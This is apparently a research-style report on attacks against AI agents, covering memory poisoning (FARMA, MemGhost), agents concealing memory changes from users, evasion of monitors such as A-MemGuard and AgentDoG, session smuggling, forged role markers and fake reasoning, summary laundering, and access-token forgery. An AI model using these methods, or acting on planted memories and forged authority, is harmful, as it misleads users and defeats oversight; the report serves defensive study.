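*CoSec* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents respect the limits of a permission when they work among several people. In its scenarios, an agent represents one user in several groups, and may, for example, learn something in a health support group that it must not repeat at work. Of the benchmark's 208 scenarios, 52 place a false, outdated or overly broad claim of authorisation in the agent's memory. The others use pressure from a participant, instructions hidden in documents, or a series of individually harmless steps that together disclose something.

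In 96 scenarios, someone's membership or role, or the relationship between groups, changes before the key request. The agent can see the current arrangements, so it has the information it needs to reject a permission that no longer applies. Rules hidden from the agent determine whether each disclosure was allowed.

CoSec counts a privacy violation only if the agent discloses protected content in something it produces, so reading a file doesn't count by itself. OpenClaw committed a violation in 29.3% of scenarios with Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 47.1% with Qwen 3.8 Max. It also completed the legitimate task in about 96% of scenarios with either model, so a user who checked only whether the work was finished would have had little reason to suspect a violation.

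The rates cover all four forms of attack, so they don't show how often a false permission in memory succeeds by itself. But Chen and colleagues repeatedly saw failures across 13 combinations of model and agent software, including acting on revoked permissions and confusion about provenance. Results also differed between agent programs that ran the same model, so a firm can't infer from a model's record in one product that it will respect permissions in another.

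### Forged reasoning

Some agents keep a log of their past decisions so that they don't have to repeat work. In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) attack this log with a method they call FARMA. In their main example, a hospital agent validates patient data before importing it into a clinical database. The attacker adds log entries stating that an earlier system has already validated data from this source. When a new batch arrives, the agent finds the entries and imports the data without validating it.

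The false entries record the work as already done, and if that were true, skipping it would be sensible. They contain no command to skip anything, which also helps them get past filters that look for suspicious commands. In the accounts-payable case, an equivalent entry would record that the agent had confirmed the supplier's new account by telephone.

In FARMA's first phase, the attacker plants a few false entries, three by default. In the second, he adds more, each citing the growing number of earlier cases as precedent. The repetition makes the agent more likely to retrieve at least one false entry and to accept the practice as established. It also defeats defences that look for outliers. One of these, A-MemGuard, flags records of reasoning that differ from the majority, which no longer works once the false entries are the majority.

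Karamchandani and colleagues evaluated the attack with 50 trials, using three models and three kinds of agent: the hospital agent, a question-answering agent and a shopping agent. The attacker tried to make the agent treat a safety step as complete and skip it. Against agents without a defence, the attack's highest success rate for any combination was 100%. It also defeated a keyword filter and A-MemGuard. The paper proposes a defence called SENTINEL.

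The attack assumes a great deal of access. The attacker can write to the agent's persistent memory repeatedly, for example through a compromised plugin, a memory shared with other users or employment at the company. They can't read the memory or watch the agent work, but they know the record format from public documentation. They also label each entry they add as verified and list the agent as its source.

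Karamchandani and colleagues point to MINJA as evidence that an attacker can plant records just by asking questions. But FARMA writes its entries directly, and it isn't obvious that someone who could only ask questions could set those labels. The 100% figure is therefore little evidence of what a stranger who has only the firm's email address could do.

The source of each memory entry has to be recorded reliably. If anyone who can write an entry can also declare its source, an attacker can mark a false entry "verified". A system that trusts this label would then give the false entry more weight than genuine entries without it.

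### One email, with nobody watching

An attacker who has only the agent's email address must get the agent to store a false record, keep the user from noticing, and make the record affect a later session. Zhang and colleagues tested all three together in an attack they call MemGhost. The attacker sends one email, receives no feedback, and doesn't know which model the agent uses or when it will read the message.

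The attacker has to practise beforehand on an imitation of the agent. Zhang and colleagues built one and trained a small language model to write attack emails for it. They rewarded the model when an email got the imitation to save the false content in lasting storage without hinting at this in its visible reply. After training, the model could write an email for a new false memory in a single attempt.

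The researchers made a benchmark called WhisperBench to test the emails. Each of its 108 cases has an inbox of ordinary emails with one attack among them, delivered through a working mail server. Each case also has a false fact or preference that the attacker wants the agent to remember, and a natural request that the user makes later in a new session. The risks include financial loss and harm to health. The researchers used 52 cases to train the attack and the other 56 to test it.

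An attack succeeds end to end only if it meets three conditions in the same case. The agent must store the false content. Its visible reply must not reveal the attempt, the content or any change to memory. In the later session, the false memory must affect the agent's behavior in the way the attacker intended. A language model judged each condition.

The agents worked in two modes. In foreground execution, the user asks the agent to check the inbox and reads its answer. In background execution, a scheduler starts the agent at set times to do a task the user defined earlier. The user may hear from it only if a certain condition is met, such as an urgent email arriving. The accounts-payable agent runs in the background when it checks for invoices overnight.

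| Model | Stored, background | End-to-end, background | End-to-end, foreground |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 71.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96.4% | 91.1% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 96.4% | 75.0% | 42.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 94.6% | 78.6% | 21.4% |

The Claude models ran in an agent built with the Claude Code SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for making agents, and GPT-5.4 ran in OpenClaw. The results of 87.5% and 71.4% were 49 and 40 of the 56 cases. Emails that simply asked the agent to save something and keep quiet about it never succeeded on GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6, so the training accounted for most of the attack's success.

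MiniMax-M2.5 stored the false content in 98.2% of foreground cases, but its foreground score is low because it also tended to include its reasoning in its replies, where the user could read about the change. Zhang and colleagues point out that users may find these attacks harder to notice as developers train agents to work more quietly.

The result for OpenClaw is far higher than in Dash and colleagues' test, where no class of attack got above 9.4%. The two teams used different models, and Dash and colleagues sometimes labelled the attacker's text as untrusted. In their test, OpenClaw also had to decide to search its memory, whereas Zhang and colleagues report that core files, including the main memory file, load into every session. MemGhost targets those files, so an attack that reaches them doesn't depend on the agent looking for the record later.

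The way Zhang and colleagues chose their cases also raises the figure. They started with 200 candidates, placed each false memory directly in OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and kept only the 108 that produced the harmful behavior. The 87.5% therefore applies to false memories they already knew would work on that agent and model. If all the discarded candidates failed, and the held-out cases were typical of the rest, success across the original 200 would be about 47%. An attacker could screen false memories in the same way.

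The test also differs from a real deployment in that it begins with the email already in the inbox, so spam filters can't block it. The agents started with a clean workspace too, and nobody tested whether the false memories would survive weeks of normal use.

### What the defences caught

Zhang and colleagues tried three existing defences, each at a different point:

- DataSentinel, which inspects incoming text for prompt injection, missed 91.6% of the attack emails.
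- Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside data, still stored the false content in 49.1% of cases.
- AgentDoG, which reviews everything the agent did against the user's task, missed 93.5% of attacks on OpenClaw but only 40.4% on the Claude Code SDK agent.

These results may slightly overstate the attack's effectiveness. The figures for DataSentinel, Meta-SecAlign and AgentDoG on OpenClaw can't come from 56 cases, but they fit totals of 107 or 108. This suggests that the evaluation covered nearly the whole benchmark, including the cases used to train the attack.

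Zhang and colleagues also tested a much simpler measure in foreground mode, where the user added a request that the agent report what it had checked and what actions it had taken. The attack's end-to-end success rate fell from 75.0% to 1.8% on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and from 48.2% to 23.2% on the Claude Code SDK agent with Sonnet 4.6. They emphasise that the attack sometimes stayed hidden even then, but no other measure they tested against the full attack reduced its success nearly as much on OpenClaw.

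The request did more to expose the false memory than to prevent it. OpenClaw still stored the attacker's content in 67.9% of cases, so the user would have to read the reply, recognise the problem and delete the record. There may be no reply to read when the agent runs in the background.

### OpenClaw's trust boundary

OpenClaw's maintainers do not treat much of this as a security vulnerability. OpenClaw's *Security Policy* classes the agent's memory files as trusted local state and says that anyone who can edit them has "already crossed the trusted operator boundary". For example, it rules out reports in which an attacker writes malicious content into a memory file and the agent's search later returns it. The maintainers also exclude prompt injection unless it gets past a separate control such as authentication or a sandbox. OpenClaw's documentation repeats this position under the heading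 "Not vulnerabilities by design".

It is reasonable to exclude attackers who already have access to the computer. Someone who can edit the memory files can probably change the agent's settings too, so protecting the memory alone would achieve little. This would exclude FARMA if the attacker got write access by breaking into the machine.

MemGhost doesn't fit the argument, because the attacker only sends an email and never has access to the computer or its files. The agent edits the memory for the attacker, which makes it a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its own permissions. It then treats the attacker's text as trusted state, although no trusted person wrote it.

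The strongest reason not to treat the memory files as trusted comes from the policy itself, which states that the model "is not a trusted principal" and that users should assume injected content can manipulate it. The model writes the memory files, so trusting them means trusting the model's output.

The OpenClaw project treats the agent's settings differently from its memory. An entry in the GitHub Advisory Database, *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, describes a flaw that let a prompt-injected model make lasting changes to protected settings. The advisory treats this as crossing a boundary between the model and the operator. A false memory also lasts and can change what the agent does, but it can't switch off a sandbox or grant the agent a new tool.

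The maintainers' better argument is that their policy excludes prompt injection. It relies on controls outside the model, such as tool restrictions and command approvals, which still apply to an agent with a false memory. But the £7,400 payment is within the accounts-payable agent's limit, and the agent makes it in a session that contains no hostile email. A rule that blocked payments whenever the agent had just read mail from an unknown sender would have applied on 3 March, when the agent made no payments.

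## How are access tokens forged, stolen or wrongly issued, and why do services accept them?

In a memory attack, the agent uses its own access token on the attacker's behalf. An attacker who holds a token that the bank accepts doesn't need the agent and can send payment requests from his own computer. Those requests also bypass the policy enforcement point, so the firm's £10,000 limit isn't applied.

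An attacker can forge a token, steal a genuine one, trick a user into granting one, or get a trusted program to request one. Only forgery requires getting past the check that the real issuer made the token, though people often use the word for all four methods.

### What a signature proves

Suppose the bank also writes the £10,000 limit into the agent's token, so that the bank's payment service can enforce the limit itself. The token then contains a list of claims, which are the issuer's statements about the holder and the holder's access, followed by a digital signature.

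| Claim | Value | What the payment service should check |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The bank's authorisation server | It trusts this issuer |
| Subject | The accounts-payable agent | This holder may make payments |
| Audience | The bank's payment service | The token is meant for this service |
| Expiry | 10:00 today | It is not yet 10:00 |
| Limit | £10,000 | The payment is no larger |

Anyone who gets hold of a typical token can read the claims and type in a different limit. The signature exposes the change. The issuer calculates it from the claims using a secret signing key, and the payment service accepts the token only if

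Verify(key, claims, signature) = true

In many systems, the issuer signs tokens with a private key and publishes a matching public key, which lets anyone verify a signature but not make one. Other systems use one shared secret for both signing and verifying, so any service that can check a token could also forge one.

A toy version of RSA, a common scheme with paired keys, shows the arithmetic. The issuer first reduces the claims to a number called a hash. Here the hash is the remainder from dividing the limit by 31, so £10,000 gives 18. To sign, the issuer raises 18 to the power of 7, which is the private key, then divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 6. To verify, the bank raises the signature to the power of 3, which is public, and divides by 33. The remainder should equal the hash.

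| Token | Hash of the limit | Signature | Bank's calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer signs £10,000 | 18 | 6 | 6³ = 216, remainder 18 | Match |
| Attacker changes the limit to £50,000 | 28 | 6 | 6³ = 216, remainder 18 | No match |
| Attacker with the private key signs £50,000 | 28 | 19 | 19³ = 6,859, remainder 28 | Match |

The bank rejects the edited token but accepts the one the attacker signed. It cannot mathematically distinguish that token from a genuine one, because the attacker signed it the same way the issuer does, with the same key. A real hash covers every claim, so changing the subject or the expiry would also break the signature, but anyone with the key could sign the changed token.

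An attacker could break the toy scheme by trying all 33 possible signatures. HMAC-SHA256, a widely used shared-secret scheme, produces 256-bit signatures, which have about 10⁷⁷ possible values. A computer that had made a trillion guesses a second since the Big Bang would have tried less than one part in 10⁴⁷ of them. An attacker could also easily work out the toy private key by factoring 33 into 3 and 11. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, and nobody has published a practical way to factor those.

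### Where forged tokens come from

Since guessing won't work, a forger needs the signing key or a service that checks tokens badly. They may steal the key or find it left in published source code. A service may fail to check the signature on part of the token, or accept a key that belongs to another issuer. It may also ignore the token's audience and accept a token issued for a different service. Galluzzo and Regenscheid list that last problem separately, as "redirect", because the token itself can be genuine.

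A correct signature shows only that someone with a particular key signed the claims. The service must also check that the key belongs to the right issuer, that the issuer is allowed to issue tokens for this kind of account, and that the token is meant for this service.

A forged token also bypasses the checks an issuer makes before issuing a genuine one, such as multi-factor authentication, because the forger never logs in with the issuer. Galluzzo and Regenscheid give the example of the SolarWinds compromise, discovered in 2020, in which attackers got past multi-factor authentication by obtaining signing certificates and making their own login statements.

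A service that only verifies the signature misses the chance to catch the forgery by looking up the token with the issuer, which would have no record of it.

Two well-documented cases involving Microsoft's identity systems show how a forged token can be accepted even at a company with many security staff. Neither was an attack on an AI agent.

### Storm-0558

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, used forged tokens to read other people's email. The attack affected 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the official US investigation. Victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

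Microsoft created the signing key in 2016 for consumer accounts only. It had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but postponed the change. Microsoft was still replacing its consumer keys by hand, and stopped altogether in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic alerts to notify the responsible teams of the age of active keys.

The Storm-0558 attackers opened government mailboxes with a consumer key that should not have worked on them. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) traces the fault to September 2018, when the company began publishing consumer and enterprise verification keys in one place. Its software library checked that a signature was mathematically correct, but developers had to add their own check that the key was the right kind for the account. The email team, which moved to the combined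 list in 2022, assumed that the library made both checks. The mail system therefore accepted a request for enterprise email signed with a consumer key.

How the group got the key remains unknown. In September 2023, Microsoft said the most probable source was a crash dump (a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails) that staff had moved to a less protected network. It corrected this in March 2024, when it said it had found no crash dump containing the key. Its leading hypothesis was still that operational errors had let the key leave the secure environment, and that the group had then reached it through an engineer's account. Galluzzo and Regenscheid described the key as "inadvertently exposed" in December 2025. That fits Microsoft's hypothesis, but the evidence Microsoft and the Board have published does not establish it.

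According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including that the group had a quantum computer able to break public-key cryptography. The US cybersecurity agency CISA tried to recreate the attack. It reproduced the group's method of extracting email but could not forge the token because it didn't have the key.

The State Department discovered the intrusion through MailItemsAccessed, a log of access to individual mail items that Microsoft provided only with a premium licence at the time. The department's security staff had written an alert rule, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, that compared the applications opening mailboxes with the usual pattern. They noticed anomalies on 15 June 2023, and the rule raised several alerts the next day. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had given false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft.

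Their log showed that something unusual was reading the mail, but not that the tokens were forged. Microsoft first assumed that the group had stolen credentials or compromised devices. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre suspected that the group was stealing tokens from iPhones and other devices, and spent two days collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could. Microsoft found only on 26 June that the tokens had not come from its identity system and had been signed with the 2016 key.

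Once Microsoft had disabled the key, no legitimate system was signing with it, so any further signature had to be the group's work. Customers had much less evidence. The Commerce Department couldn't review past activity in its mailboxes because it didn't have the premium licence. Microsoft initially told it that the group first got in on 21 June, but logs later showed access from 6 June.

### The actor-token flaw in Microsoft Entra ID

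An attacker can sometimes forge an access token without stealing a key. In *One Token to rule them all*, Dirk-jan Mollema (2025) described a flaw in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service for organisations, that would have let him act as an administrator at almost any customer. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the official record of the flaw, rates its severity at 10, the maximum.

The flaw concerned "actor tokens", which Microsoft's own services used to act for users. For example, when the email service Exchange needed to look something up for an employee, Entra issued it a signed actor token, which Exchange put inside a second, unsigned token that named the employee. Microsoft's design therefore let anyone who held an actor token name any user, and gave nobody a way to revoke the token for 24 hours.

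The main protection was supposed to be that an actor token worked only within one tenant, the separate area of Entra that belongs to each customer. But an old interface, Azure AD Graph, did not check that the signed token and the unsigned one came from the same tenant. Mollema requested an actor token in his own test tenant and named a user in another. He expected a refusal, but the interface accepted the token. He then acted as a Global Administrator, the most powerful role, though only in tenants he was entitled to test.

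The actor token's signature was genuine, so Verify would have returned true. No signature covered the forged claim, which named the user Exchange was acting for and that user's tenant.

Mollema found that the victim's logs would have shown very little, because Entra didn't log the issuing of actor tokens and the old interface gave customers no record of what anyone had read through it. An attacker who changed something would usually have left an entry in the audit log, but under the name of the administrator he was impersonating, so a defender who didn't know about the flaw would probably have taken it for that administrator's work. The entry would also have included the display name of Exchange, and Mollema and two other researchers turned this odd combination into a search rule.

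Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft deployed a worldwide fix three days later. In August it also stopped applications from using his method to obtain actor tokens for the old interface. Microsoft said its internal telemetry showed no abuse. Customers can't confirm that nobody read their data, because they never had logs of reads. According to SecurityWeek, Microsoft told customers in a September notice that they didn't need to do anything.

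### Agent platforms with published keys

Some agent platforms have made forgery much easier by shipping with a signing key that anyone can look up. PraisonAI Platform, which manages teams of AI agents, signs its tokens with a shared secret. If the person installing it didn't set one, the platform used a default written in its public source code, so anyone who read the code could forge a token for any user, including the owner of a workspace. OSV's *CVE-2026-47410* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates the severity at 9.8 out of 10.

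The developers had anticipated the mistake and added a check to stop the software from running with the default secret. But the check was turned off on development systems, and the software treated every system as a development system by default. If nobody changed the settings, the software therefore ran with the default secret and no check.

The entry, published on 21 July 2026, says that version 0.1.4 fixes the problem. Two days later, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3525* (2026) reported that it doesn't. The developers had copied the same check into a second part of the program, where it was also off by default. When the person who found this flaw installed version 0.1.4 with its default settings, the software accepted a forged token. The later entry lists 0.1.6 as the fixed version and recommends that the software refuse to start without a strong secret, whatever its other settings.

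The 9.8 rating slightly overstates how easily an outsider could take over a particular workspace, because the attacker must put the owner's user number in the token, and those numbers are random. But any other member of the workspace can look up the number, and it may also appear in logs. An attacker who has the number could delete the workspace or remove its members. Neither entry reports that anyone has done this.

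Flowise, a tool for building AI agents, had the same kind of fault. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-35304* describes weak default secrets in Flowise's code. The code also had default values for the issuer and audience claims. If an installation kept all the defaults, an attacker who knew them could put the expected values in a forged token, so checking those claims would have offered no protection.

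Exploiting these cases takes far less skill than Storm-0558 did, because the software distributed the key to everyone, while the Storm-0558 attackers had to obtain a key that Microsoft kept secret. Conventional web software has had the same problem for years. In an agent platform, though, a forged login may also give the attacker control of agents that hold credentials for other services.

### Genuine tokens in the wrong hands

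An attacker who steals a token from a log, a configuration file or a compromised computer doesn't need a signing key or a flaw in how services check tokens. According to the Board, in 2021, two years before it used forged tokens, Storm-0558 captured a login token from a Microsoft engineer's compromised device and replayed it to enter the company's network as the engineer. Microsoft suspects that this intrusion is connected to the theft of the signing key but has no direct evidence.

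*How AI Agents Get Impersonated (and How to Stop It)*, an article by ZITADEL, which sells identity software, says that after a theft every line in the service's log will contain the agent's name. This is true of bearer tokens, although the log may also contain an unfamiliar network address.

An attacker can also persuade a user to grant a token. The user logs in on the real website, completes multi-factor authentication and approves access for a program that the attacker controls. The phishing service EvilTokens worked this way in 2026, according to an article in The Hacker News that was contributed by a commercial partner and recommends a product for managing such grants. Multi-factor authentication doesn't prevent this, because the user completes it for the attacker's program. Changing the password may not help either. The victims' refresh tokens, which let a program obtain new access tokens,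 survived password changes and could last for weeks or months, so someone had to revoke the grant itself.

The attacker needs a program for the user to approve. Some issuers let new programs register themselves without checking who is asking. ZITADEL warns that an attacker can use this to register a program that looks as legitimate to the issuer as the firm's real agent.

An attacker can also trick a trusted program into requesting a token, which makes the program a "confused deputy". Suppose the accounts-payable agent is allowed to request access to the payroll system but rarely does. Hidden text in an invoice might get it to request a payroll token and use it for the attacker. The issuer would grant the request because it came from a known program with the right credentials and permission to access payroll. The token would be genuine but wrongly issued. If the agent already held a broad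 token that covered payroll, the attacker wouldn't need a new one.

The logs differ mainly in what the issuer recorded:

| | Issuer's log | Service's log |
|---|---|---|
| Forgery | No record of issuing this token | A request from whichever user or agent the forger named |
| Theft | A normal token issued to the agent | A request from the agent, perhaps from a new address |
| Tricked user | A real login, followed by the user's approval of a program | A request from that program with the user's permission |
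| Tricked program | A request from a known program for a permitted token | A request from that program, and perhaps the user's name |

In every case the service can record a successful request with a valid token. An investigator can recognise a forgery by comparing the service's log with the issuer's, but only if the issuer records every token it issues and the service records enough to identify each one. That comparison would not have worked for the flaw Mollema found, because Entra kept no record of actor tokens even when it issued them properly. Galluzzo and Regenscheid report that in many cases defenders could detect the compromise only by studying account activity and cloud logs, as the State Department did.

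How to stop the attack depends on whether the token was stolen, forged or wrongly issued. The firm can revoke a stolen token or wait for it to expire. A forger who has the signing key can immediately make another token with a new expiry time, so the issuer must replace the key and every service must stop accepting the old one. Revoking wrongly issued tokens doesn't help much if the tricked program can request more.

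### What agents change

None of this requires an AI agent. But agents give attackers more tokens to find, and often more time to use them.

An agent that works alone must be able to reach its credentials while it runs. Developers often put these credentials in configuration files and then publish the files by accident. According to ZITADEL, the security company GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol in 2025, of which 2,117, or about 9%, still worked. These files are a new source of leaks but so far a small one, accounting for less than a tenth of one percent of the nearly 29 million new secrets GitGuardian counted on public GitHub that year.

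The quickest way to set up an agent is often to give it an employee's token. ZITADEL notes that the agent then gets all the access that token carries, which is often everything the employee can reach. If an attacker steals the token, the log records the employee, the agent and the thief under the same name, and an investigator has to work out which of them took each action.

Tokens also tend to stay valid after the task they were issued for is done. If an agent needs ten minutes to pay the morning's invoices but its token lasts all day, a thief can use the token for the rest of the day. ZITADEL recommends that the token expire when the task ends, which developers have to set up deliberately. PraisonAI's tokens lasted 30 days by default, while Galluzzo and Regenscheid generally recommend one hour. A shorter default wouldn't have stopped anyone forging PraisonAI tokens, since forgers could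 set the expiry time themselves.

Token misuse is easier to miss when an agent works unattended. A person might notice a payment she didn't make or a login alert on her phone, but an agent doesn't normally check whether someone else is using its token. A request in the middle of the night is also less suspicious when the agent often works then.

Users may also approve so many agents and add-ons that they stop reading the permission screens. The Hacker News describes an employee who lets one assistant read her email and calendar, another open the company's shared drive, and a third connect to the customer database. Each approval may be reasonable, but together they link systems whose owners never agreed to connect them, and no single system's log shows the whole path between them. In the Salesloft Drift incident of 2025, attackers misused tokens for an integration that hundreds of companies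 had approved.

Finally, agents pass tokens between tools. Suppose the accounts-payable agent uses an outside tool to read scanned invoices, and its developer sends the payment token with each scan. If it is a bearer token, the tool's operator, or anyone who breaks into the tool, can make payments. A token whose audience was the scanning tool would do much less damage, provided the bank checked the audience. Surapani and colleagues note that the user who asks for a task, the model that chooses an action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be separate.

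## How does false trust pass from one agent to another?

So far the accounts-payable agent has worked alone. A larger firm might split the job among three agents, with one reading the mailbox, one keeping the suppliers' records and one making payments. Each agent then relies on what another reports, so an outsider's claim can reach the payment agent as a message from inside the firm.

Agents hand work to each other in two main ways. An agent can create a sub-agent for a task, give it instructions and background, and read its report when it finishes. Or it can send the task to a remote agent, which another company may run. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard for this kind of exchange.

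When a sub-agent finishes, the host program puts its report into the parent model's context under a label that names the sender. The host can identify the sender because it ran the sub-agent, but the model receives only the text. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested these labels in three coding agents by having a sub-agent write a false sender label inside its own report. Claude Code rewrote the false label, and Gemini CLI wrapped the whole report so that the false label was visibly part of it. Codex CLI inserted the report unchanged, so the false label looked exactly like a real one. None of the three authenticated the sender cryptographically. The researchers did not test whether the parent model would believe the false label.

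### Sub-agents that inherit a false memory

A sub-agent needs some background, and the simplest way to provide it is to copy everything the parent has. In *When Child Inherits*, Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) found that OpenClaw does this for sub-agents that hold their own conversations. These sub-agents receive the parent's chat history and tool settings, including any false record. If they create their own sub-agents the same way, they pass the record on, so one false record in the main agent can reach every agent below it.

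Cai and colleagues demonstrated this with a harmless rule. They told the main agent to read out a certain file whenever someone used the word "popcorn", then had it create a sub-agent to tell jokes about history. They changed the file and said "popcorn" to the sub-agent, which read out the new contents although nobody had told it the rule. They report the same weakness with models from five other vendors, but give no success rates. The sub-agent may have found the rule in a file that both agents read rather than in the copied conversation, but an attacker's rule could spread either way.

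Deleting a false record from the parent may come too late, because a sub-agent that started five minutes earlier still has its copy and isn't notified of the deletion. Cai and colleagues derived this case from their model of the system, but tested a related one, in which the main agent recorded a file as safe and that record remained in place after a sub-agent changed the file. A firm that discovers a false account number would therefore need to correct or stop every sub-agent still running.

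Hermes and another agent program, Agent Zero, start each sub-agent with a prompt written for its role, so a false record spreads only if the parent includes it. This would help less with payments than with tasks that don't need the false record, because a parent that delegates the payment of an invoice has to pass on the supplier's account number, which the attacker changed.

Sub-agents often inherit authority as well. In all 45 of Li and colleagues' runs, a sub-agent could write outside its assigned folder exactly when its parent could. In OpenClaw, Cai and colleagues told one sub-agent to shut down another that the main agent had created, and the first sub-agent complied without asking the main agent. An attacker who controlled one sub-agent might use this to shut down another that was checking its work.

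### Instructions slipped into a session

Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, describes an attack it calls agent session smuggling, which exploits the memory that two agents in an A2A session keep of their earlier messages. The victim's agent sends an ordinary request. Before answering, the malicious remote agent sends extra messages, which the victim's agent handles as part of the job. The remote agent then returns the expected answer. The user normally sees only the final result.

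Unit 42 built a financial assistant that delegated market research to a malicious research assistant. In one demonstration, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking clarifying questions, and the financial assistant gradually disclosed its instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the second, the user asked for a news summary and received one, but the financial assistant also bought 10 shares the user had not requested. For the second demonstration, Unit 42 assumed the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had.

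These demonstrations show that the attack is possible but not how often it would work, and Unit 42 has not seen real attackers use it. The attack doesn't depend on a flaw in A2A. The financial assistant was talking to the agent it had chosen, over a working connection, and trusted that agent's messages more than it should have.

A2A agents introduce themselves with an agent card, which describes what the agent can do and where to reach it. Unit 42 recommends that agents sign their cards cryptographically to stop attackers from posing as someone else's agent, but acknowledges that a signature can't stop a trusted agent from turning malicious. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) describes a malicious agent that hides instructions in its card, which another agent's model may follow when it reads the card to decide who should do a task. A card with hidden instructions could still have a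 valid signature.

### Text that imitates another role

The host uses special markers to label each part of the model's input as the developer's instructions (the system message), the user's requests or the results of tools. Tool results are meant to carry the least authority. An attacker can put copies of these markers in a web page or email. When a tool returns that content, part of it looks like a new message from the user.

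In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) tested this on two benchmarks of simulated agent tasks. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out every step the attacker wanted. The table shows averages for six models with published markers.

| Benchmark | Plain text | Imitated markers | Imitated conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 5.2% | 32.1% | 39.0% |
| InjecAgent | 15.1% | 45.9% | 52.3% |

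In the last column, the attacker used the markers to fake an entire conversation in which the user and the assistant had already discussed and agreed on the action.

The effect of imitated markers varied widely between models. On InjecAgent, they raised the attack's success rate on GLM-4.5 from zero to 57.3% but made almost no difference on Grok-2, whose real markers are less distinct. Markers copied from other models succeeded against GLM-4.5 in at most 0.3% of cases, so the attack worked because it imitated GLM-4.5's own markers, not because its wording was persuasive. Keeping markers secret didn't reliably protect a model. GPT-4o's are unpublished, but markers copied from Qwen-3 still raised the success rate against it from 9.6% to 31.7%. All these models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

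A host can remove the markers from outside text before the model reads it. That should stop exact copies, but Chang and colleagues found that slightly misspelled markers still worked better than plain text on the three models they tried.

One explanation is that models rely more on how a text sounds than on its role marker when assigning it a role (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, 2026). The researchers wrapped identical passages in different role markers and trained a simple classifier to recognise the marker from the model's internal activity. The classifier could then estimate which role the model assigned to any piece of text. When the researchers marked real user messages as tool results in four open-weight models, the classifier still put the probability that the model was treating them as user text at 76% to 88% on average.

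Ye and colleagues then made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a secret file. They kept the command the same but varied the text around it, which sometimes claimed that the user had written what followed. The attack succeeded in 2% of the attempts where the command registered least as user text and 70% of those where it registered most. The surrounding text may also have influenced the model in ways the classifier didn't measure, and the models they probed were fairly small, at 20 to 120 billion parameters. Still, the result suggests that removing markers won't be enough if an ordinary sentence can have much the same effect.

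Ye and colleagues also tried adding text that imitated the model's own reasoning. Ordinary injected commands succeeded in at most 2% of attempts on most models, and the fake reasoning raised this to between 56% and 70%. In a related test, success fell from 61% to 10% when a separate program rewrote the fake reasoning in a different style but kept the argument. Messages between agents may be especially prone to this problem, because a language model writes them and their style may resemble the receiver's own reasoning. Ye and colleagues did not test such messages.

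### Summaries that change who said something

The summary that an agent writes when its context fills up gives an attacker a chance to turn an outsider's statement into the user's.

*Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) traces the problem to how some coding agents prepare the conversation for the summariser. They turn it into one long text, with a written label showing who sent each message. If a web page contains a line with the user's label, the summariser can't distinguish it from a real message and records it as the user's instruction. The agent then discards the original conversation, including the evidence that the line came from a web page, in a process Dabirsiaghi calls laundering.

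He planted text that falsely showed the user approving a certain command in advance, and tested nine agents with three models each. Five of them (pi, opencode, Cline, Aider and OpenHands) convert the conversation to labelled text, and they attributed the approval to the user in 72 of 75 summaries. The other four (Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue) keep each sender in a separate data field that the text can't alter, and they attributed the approval to the user in none of their 60 summaries. Those summaries often still mentioned the approval, but as something the agent had read in a document. Codex therefore resists forgery in its summaries but not in its sub-agent reports, so a firm has to check each point where text is passed on.

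Dabirsiaghi next gave pi's summaries to a new agent that could run commands. It ran the attacker's command in all five trials after a fairly short conversation, and in two of five after a conversation ten times as long. The results were the same when the user's approval was genuine, and the agent never ran the command without any approval. There were few trials, but nothing in them suggests that the agent could tell the false approval from a real one.

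When Dabirsiaghi ran pi as a user would, the attack's success rate fell to about half, because pi had sometimes examined the web page and recorded doubts about it, which also went into the summary. A command to steal credentials never ran, even when the false approval had reached the summary. The test agent had no approval prompts or sandbox, which is pi's normal design, but a stricter product could block the attacker's command.

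Developers can fix this fault by keeping senders in a separate field, or by altering any labels in outside text. Neither measure would correct a false statement that the summary attributes to the right source. The problem can also last beyond one session. In a demonstration on Amazon Bedrock Agents, Unit 42 used a web page to manipulate the summary the agent saves to long-term memory, and the attacker's instructions reappeared in later sessions.

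### One false claim and three agents

Suppose the firm's three agents sign their messages to one another and check the signatures they receive. An attacker registers a web domain that resembles the packaging supplier's and uses it to email the mailbox agent.

| Step | The claim at this point | Identity authenticated | What nobody has checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker emails the mailbox agent | "We have changed banks" | The domain that sent the email | Whether the domain belongs to the supplier |
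| Mailbox agent writes to the records agent | The supplier has changed banks | The mailbox agent | Whether the supplier sent the email |
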